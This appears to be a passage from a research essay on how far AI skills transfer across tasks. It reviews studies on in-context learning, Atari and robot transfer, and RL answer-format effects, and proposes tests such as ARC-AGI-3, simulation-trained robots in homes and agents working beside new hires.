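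*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift from memorising to generalising in several settings. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports two thresholds in the number of training rules for small transformers that predict sequences of symbols. With few rules, the network memorised them, and with very many, it learned a general method and kept it. Between the thresholds, it learned the general method first, then switched to memorising the rules as training continued. The researchers think the upper threshold is where the network can no longer store each rule separately. A developer who tests for transfer early in training could therefore see a success that later disappears.

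Training on many tasks is not enough if they are all alike. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used similar problems with ten weights and treated each task as a direction in ten-dimensional space. They trained networks only on tasks within a certain angle of one fixed direction. When that angle was less than about 120°, the networks did well only on tasks within it. Above that, the networks did about equally well on every task, even those pointing the opposite way.

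In ten dimensions, a range of 120° contains about 94% of all directions, so networks trained on that range had covered most of the field. With noisy data, the networks needed about 135°, which is more than 99%. Networks trained on much narrower ranges still carried over to some extent. The experiment is good evidence that variety can produce a general method, but it only weakly supports the idea that a small sample of office tasks would prepare a model for all office work.

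Variety also seems to help in reinforcement learning. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared a model trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with one trained on 20,000 artificial problems of four kinds. The second model did better at maths, which neither training set included. But the sets also differ in other ways, so variety may not be the whole reason.

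### The puzzle of Atari games

Atari games were the standard test for reinforcement learning in the 2010s, and skills often carried over poorly between them. In *Actor-Mimic* (2015), an agent that had already learned several games needed about 5 million fewer frames of practice in Breakout and two other games, or around four days less computing. The earlier training made little difference in some games and seemed to slow learning in Robotank, the only first-person 3D game in the set. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) grouped games that look and play alike, and found that adding data from similar games to pretraining lowered scores in most of them.

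Some AI researchers attribute failed transfer to a lack of variety within each game. They build on *Understanding RL vision*, a study of the game CoinRun. Its diversity hypothesis is that networks develop features people can recognise, such as one that responds to enemies, when the training levels are varied enough. Breakout always has the same walls and colours, so a network can play it by reacting to particular patches of pixels, which doesn't help in another game, without learning anything as general as "ball". Lighting, angle and background all vary between photographs, so such shortcuts fail and the network has to learn features that work elsewhere.

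On this view, data generated by a program should usually transfer badly, unless the same kind of program could have produced the target tasks, as in XLand. TabPFN is a partial exception. Training on synthetic tables prepares it for real ones, but its designers worked hard to make the synthetic tables varied.

Later experiments suggest that training on some Atari games can help with others. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) pretrained agents on 41 games, then trained them on a million steps of data from each of five new ones. Every pretraining method beat an agent trained from scratch on the same amount of new data. In *Multi-Environment Pretraining Enables Transfer to Action Limited Datasets* (2022), pretraining on four other games raised scores by up to about 500% when few of the target game's recordings included the player's actions.

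The choice of comparison may explain the difference better than variety does. In the 2021 experiment, the comparison agent had pretrained on 750,000 frames of the target game, so training on other games could add little and could interfere. In the 41-game study, the comparison agent had no pretraining, which made it easier to beat. The four-game study had few recorded actions from the target game, so data from the other games could help more, just as English text helped most when Python was scarce.

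### Prior knowledge

When a language model improves at a task it didn't practise, the source training may have taught it nothing new. It may already have had the skill from pretraining, memorised the test, or only changed how it writes its answers. Only a skill learned from the source training could also help with work that pretraining barely covered.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured the effect of answer format in four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each pair consisting of a model before and after RL on maths. On one question about speed, the original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model gave the same answer but put the letter B in the box that maths graders check, so a grader that reads only the box marked only the trained model correct. With commonly used graders, the average gain on three multiple-choice tests outside maths was 22.5 points.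 With a grader that also recognised answers in ordinary text, it was 4.0 points, so format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. In a 32-billion-parameter pair, format accounted for almost none of the gain, so other results shouldn't all be reduced by the same proportion.

According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, rewarding answers at random raised one Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something already in the model. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

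The Qwen model's apparent gain may be due to memorized test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model did so for 3.8%. The review also discusses two rival explanations. The training method may, as a side effect, strengthen the model's habit of reasoning in code, or the gain may come from the model's general strength. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the official chat template had lowered the Qwen model's starting score, so much of the apparent gain only brought the model back to its score without the template.

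The effect of training depends partly on what the model has already learned. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained different saved versions of an OLMo-2 model on the same answers with the same random rewards and got different results.

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what data commercial models are pretrained on, so Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, built small models and controlled all of their training data. They pretrained the models on artificial arithmetic problems, most set in one context, such as animals in a zoo. A second context, such as teachers in a school, used the same arithmetic but appeared only in the simplest problems. They varied how common the second context was in pretraining, then trained the models by RL on 200,000 problems, half in each context.

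RL failed to extend the skill to the second context when that context had made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%. About 100,000 practice problems in that context did not make up for the missing pretraining. With 1%, the models learned to solve problems there that took up to 20 operations. The models were pretrained on 10 billion tokens, so even 1% is about 100 million tokens.

This is causal evidence for the guess by Cheng and colleagues that models improve at maths, code and science after almost any further training because pretraining text contains so much of all three. But the models that Zhang, Neubig and Yue built had 100 million parameters and were trained only on arithmetic problems, so the 1% figure is not a threshold for commercial models.

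A model may also know every step of a task but be unable to learn the whole. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained small models that could perform each operation reliably but never combined them into a complete solution. Because the models never succeeded, RL had nothing to reward and they didn't improve. After they were given a modest number of worked examples showing how to combine the operations, RL produced large gains. An agent might therefore learn every skill a purchasing job requires by practicing on code, but still need a developer to demonstrate the job a few times.

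### Facts that nobody wrote down

An experienced accountant in the first week at a new firm can reconcile the accounts, spot a duplicate invoice and work out the tax on an unusual lease without having seen this firm's books before. But the accountant can't work out from skill alone that the largest customer always pays late in December, or that the owner wants to approve every payment over $5,000. The accountant has to hear these things from someone, find them in a document or learn them by making a mistake.

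A worker can't deduce a fact if two firms could differ on it yet look identical in everything the worker has seen. Such facts can raise λ, the term in the bound from Ben-David and colleagues for the lowest error any single rule can achieve, summed over both firms. If the firms want opposite decisions on the same 20% of payments, any single rule is wrong about each of those payments at one firm or the other, so λ is at least 20 points. Practice at the first firm cannot reduce it.

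Most jobs depend on local facts that a system can learn only from target data, though it may not need much. Suppose a firm has 20 independent yes-or-no conventions, each equally likely to go either way. Even a perfect reasoner would need 20 yes-or-no answers to learn them all, and a poor learner might need thousands of examples.

How long those answers take to collect depends on how the facts can be learned. An agent can read a written policy in seconds, and a colleague can explain an unwritten rule in a sentence. Other facts, such as how many customers leave after a price rise, appear only in results, and a more skilled agent has to wait just as long for them. Some knowledge is hard to put into words. The biologist in Patel's story could tell macrophages from lookalikes on one laboratory's slides, but would probably find it easier to mark 50 examples than to write down the rule.

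Ben-David and colleagues also worked out how a learner should combine a few target examples with many source examples. The learner minimises a weighted average of its errors on the two, with weight α on the target. This average differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α) × (distance + λ). In the spam example, distance and λ total 12 points, so the difference is at most 6 points when α is 0.5 and 3 points when α is 0.75. But a few emails from the new user give a noisy estimate of the target error, so the learner should rely mostly on the source at first and give the user's mail more weight as examples accumulate.

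### Matching explanations to cases

Coverage best explains the robot results. The simulators for walking and flying came close to real conditions, but simulators reproduce contact between objects less accurately, which fits the lower success rates for handling objects. If other software tools require kinds of interaction that neither code nor search includes, coverage also explains why practice at code and search did not improve performance with those tools.

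Task diversity explains the contrast between CoinRun and XLand. Diversity and realism together explain the results on invented tables, which have to be varied enough to prevent memorising and realistic enough to include the patterns in a hospital's records. Prior knowledge best explains the lopsided results between logic and maths in the experiments by Yang and colleagues.

Transfer can fail when a task depends on facts that were missing from training. Designers choose each game's mechanics freely, so training on a thousand other games helped little with the mechanics of a new one. Missing facts may also partly explain why OpenAI's agents did so badly on code for serving models, which has to fit the company's private systems.

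None of the four explanations fully accounts for the text-game results. Much of the gain on Reasoning Gym probably came from learning to finish an answer within the length limit, but that doesn't explain why games were slightly better preparation than maths. Creus Castanyer and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.38 to 2.02 points for the games' lead, but it reflects only the choice of test problems. Rich observations and long plans could explain the advantage of Sokoban over household tasks, but only if they turn out to matter in many more than four environments.

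The robot in General Intuition's office can't be used to test the explanations until someone measures how well it would do without the game clips. The rise in accepted freelance projects doesn't show which explanation is right, because all four could fit it and the developers haven't disclosed how they trained the models.

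## Tests that would decide the question

Five tests could supply much of the missing evidence on how far skills carry over, though the last would take many months.

### Removing a subject from all training

The cleanest test would remove one subject, such as tax, from all of a model's training data, including its pretraining text. Researchers would then train the model on tax examples until it prepared returns as well as a newly qualified accountant, and do the same with an untrained network of the same size. The saving factor would be the number of examples the untrained network needed divided by the number the model needed.

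Strong transfer would mean that a few hundred examples were enough. If the model needed hundreds of thousands, developers would have to gather data for each profession separately. A high factor alone wouldn't establish strong transfer. If the untrained network needs 100 million examples, a factor of 1,000 still leaves 100,000, which is more than most professions could easily supply.

Removing a subject such as tax from training data is hard because it also comes up in novels, newspapers and divorce cases. Levine and colleagues instead used a cutoff date for their pre-1931 models, but some later text still got through. The most accurate scanning software also sometimes inserts modern facts when it transcribes old books. The team used Claude to grade answers while training the model to hold a conversation, and an early version wrote in lists after this training.

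A cutoff date also removes much more than one subject. The model with the 1930 cutoff did worse on standard tests than a matching model trained on web data, but the gap shrank by about half when the team left out questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

A later experiment trained such a model on a lot of task-specific data. In *talkie-1930-coder*, ricdomolm reports training the 1930 model and a web-pretrained model on the same 100,000 recorded sessions of a coding agent doing software engineering. The 1930 model then solved 4.48% of 446 real software problems and the web-pretrained model solved 5.75%, a difference of about six problems.

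With this much target data, a model pretrained on almost no code did nearly as well as one pretrained on plenty. But both scored so low that a difference might appear only in better models. The comparison also lacks an untrained network, so we can't tell whether pretraining on old books helped at all. Repeating it with an untrained network, and with 1,000 and 10,000 sessions, could give a saving factor.

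*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a more extreme version, in which a network trains only on generated sequences that share some statistics of real text but none of its content or syntax. The network then has to infer what it can about natural language from the passage it is given. This avoids leakage completely, but predicting text is very different from real-world tasks such as preparing a tax return.

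### Plotting the saving factor

To learn how the saving factor changes as laboratories buy more environments, researchers would need to train copies of a model on different amounts of source material and measure the factor for each copy. Suppose a model with no source training needs 10,000 corrected examples to draft contracts to a fixed standard. The table shows two invented outcomes.

| Source environments | Factor, if it keeps rising | Examples still needed | Factor, if it levels off | Examples still needed |
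|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 5,000 | 2 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1,667 | 4 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 556 | 4.8 | 2,083 |
| 100,000 | 54 | 185 | 5 | 2,000 |

If each example costs $1,000 and a thousand occupations behave like this one, target data would cost $10 billion with no source training. With 100,000 environments, the cost falls to $185 million if the factor keeps rising and to $2 billion if it levels off. Another tenfold increase in environments would cut the $185 million to about $62 million and leave the $2 billion almost unchanged.

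The two curves are identical at 100 environments and so close at 1,000 that measurement noise could hide the difference. The experiment therefore has to cover a wide range of environment counts, which makes it expensive. A second set of runs should keep the number of tasks fixed and vary only the number of kinds of task, to separate the effect of variety from the effect of amount.

A rising curve could be misleading, because a collection of 100,000 environments will probably include a few about contracts, which count as target data. A flat curve could mean that the model is too small to benefit from more practice. A law firm that needs 99% reliability should also look at the curve measured at that level.

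Researchers have measured parts of such curves. Hernandez and colleagues varied the amount of Python and the model size, but tried only two mixtures of source text. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* measures a transfer gap, which corresponds to the curve that levels off. In XLand, training on a larger pool of tasks raised AdA's scores, but the same program generated the training and test tasks.

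### New games with unstated rules

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation that tests how quickly an agent learns something unfamiliar. It consists of 135 small games made for it, 110 of them private. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It isn't told the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

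The designers tried to rule out help from outside knowledge, so the games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable objects such as flowers. They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

An agent's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people:

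level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An agent gets a small bonus for taking fewer actions than the human figure, and time spent thinking doesn't count. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15, the second 2/15, and so on. An agent that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%.

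Ten members of the public try each game for the first time, and the human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who complete it. Because this leaves out people who got stuck, an agent that matches the baseline is doing better than a typical member of the public. At launch, the baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten solved each one.

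In March 2026 no leading model scored above 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. An agent could score 0.5% by matching people on the first level of one in every 13 games and failing everything else. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from two slightly later models, which also scored below 0.5%. The models sometimes abandoned a correct idea about the rules or held on to a wrong one.

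Scores then rose quickly. The table combines figures from *ARC-AGI-3*, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not given |
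| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. A second setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol went from solving no level beyond the first in one game to solving all six.

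Critics cited in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that rival developers can't use the software behind GPT-6 Astra's top score. That matters for ranking companies, but the second setup seems fairer for comparing the model with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

In that setup, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence that an AI can learn a small, unfamiliar game from as little experience as a person needs. But GPT-6 Astra costs over $300 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they tried.

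The main doubt is whether developers trained their models on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with its earlier puzzles, perhaps by accident. When Gemini 3 worked on one of them, it used the puzzles' standard number code for colours, though its instructions hadn't mentioned that code.

Claude Opus 5 drew similar suspicions because Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, it improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, though the results can't show what data Anthropic used.

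Low scores can mislead too. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games, built to test how much of the difficulty was visual. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than AI models. The copies weren't exact, but some of the early gap probably came from difficulty reading the grid rather than learning the rules.

A stricter test would use a new game format kept secret until test day. It would also include chance, other players and games that last for days, since the current games are short and entirely predictable. If skills transfer strongly, models should do well on the first day. If scores on each new format start near zero and rise only after developers have seen it, the skill is narrower than it looks. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 followed the second pattern, but models were also improving at almost everything else, which could also explain the rise.

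The foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and the scores at launch will be better evidence about transfer than later ones. But the test is meant to measure the invention of new ideas, so low scores might only show that it is harder.

### Simulation-trained robots in unfamiliar homes

Developers would train a robot entirely in simulation, and someone else would choose 50 homes after the training was finished. The robot would do chores in those homes with no scan of the rooms, no practice in them and no remote help. A person who had never visited the homes would do the same chores, and so would a second robot trained on real demonstrations. Without the second robot, nobody could tell whether the first one failed because of its training or because the chores were too hard for any current robot.

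Strong transfer would mean the simulation-trained robot did about as well as the other one, and reliably enough for a household to accept. If it did badly at first but caught up after an hour of practice in each home, that would support the weaker claim that robots need only a little target data.

The closest result so far is *FetchMan*'s 73% success rate at fetching objects in places it had never seen. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a related test from November 2026, in which nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid. They had five practice runs at each task before being tested on new scenes. All nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 trials they got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack. These models had not been trained as robot policies, so the result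 is weak evidence about what such policies can learn in simulation, but it shows the familiar gap between moving around and handling objects.

Differences in control software can also distort the comparison. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, GPT-6 Astra had to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. With better control software, the same model succeeded in all 10, with a median of 4 minutes. Both robots in the homes would therefore need the same control software.

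A high success rate in a workplace doesn't settle the question either. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, but not how much data from those lines the robot had trained on. A production line also varies far less than 50 kitchens. Simulated rooms, at least, are getting easier to produce. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Google's Genie 4 generates three-dimensional environments in which robots can practise.

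### Months on the job beside new employees

In the most direct test, ordinary organisations would randomly assign each vacant post to either a new hire or an AI agent for six months. Both would get the same documents, instructions and access to colleagues. The posts should be ones for which no training environment exists, such as running a museum's membership scheme or organising a hospital department's move to a new building.

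Each week, the employers would record how much acceptable work each worker did and how many corrections each needed. Suppose the agent does 60% of the job acceptably in the first week and 65% in the last, while the new employee goes from 30% to 90%. A one-week test would favour the agent, even though it learns little over the full trial. Strong transfer would mean the agent improved about as fast as the person, with a similar number of corrections.

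The test would need about 80 posts in each group to have a good chance of distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 60% one. Colleagues might also quietly fix the agent's mistakes, which would make it look better than it was. A developer could replace the model several times in six months, so the result would apply to an old version.

Most existing tests of paid work last hours or days, and the real shops that Claude ran had no human trainee for comparison. AI agents ran 15 real businesses for 77 hours and all of them lost money, according to a December article on the website that published Faisal's report. Most human founders would probably also lose money in their first three days.

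### Whether laboratories buy fewer environments

Laboratories' budgets could provide an earlier, indirect sign. Spending on new environments should fall as models get better at learning new jobs without them.

*ARC-AGI-3* implies this won't happen soon. It argues that reasoning models can automate work only where they already have enough knowledge of the domain and a way to check answers exactly. On this view, automation will spread as companies pay for data and ways to check answers, starting where the return is highest.

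Spending can also fall for reasons unrelated to transfer. Investors may cut budgets, or models may start building the environments themselves.

Better transfer could increase spending. Suppose an environment costs $220,000 and is worth $100,000 to a laboratory for each type of job it improves. The laboratory would buy it if it improved five types of job, but not if it improved only one. The number of practice tasks a model needs for each new type of job, regardless of who makes them, would be a more useful measure than spending. Laboratories could measure this, but they keep much of their training secret.

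### What the predictions for 2027 would show

Dated public predictions provide another check. In the conversation that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil still expects that by 2027 AI will beat any game on Steam and control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

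If the predictions about games and laundry come true, that won't show which view is right, because a superintelligence could do both. If they fail, that would count more against Kokotajlo's forecast than Erdil's. The predictions also don't specify how the AI learns. Beating games released after the model's training, on a first attempt, would be strong evidence of transfer, but the evidence would be weak if the AI had practiced each game for thousands of hours.

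The larger disagreement is about whether AI research can speed itself up. Kokotajlo puts the chance that such a speed-up produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%. If this happens, an observer who started out trusting both forecasters equally, and who treats Kokotajlo's figure as 50%, should put 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or 71%, on Kokotajlo's view. If it doesn't, the observer should put 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 62%, on Erdil's. Either outcome would leave a lot of doubt about whose reasoning was right.

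Changes in data requirements along the way would be more informative. Erdil doubts that AI can keep improving itself by many orders of magnitude with a fixed amount of computing power and a roughly fixed supply of real data. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and expects AI's need for so much data to disappear fairly quickly afterwards. If he is right, the saving factor for ordinary jobs should then rise sharply without anyone collecting much more data from those jobs.

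If an AI company automates its research and its next model learns a purchasing job from a week of experience and a few dozen corrections, that would strongly support Kokotajlo's view. If the company automates its research but each new job still takes thousands of examples, Erdil's date of 2040 would look more plausible, even if robots were folding laundry by then.
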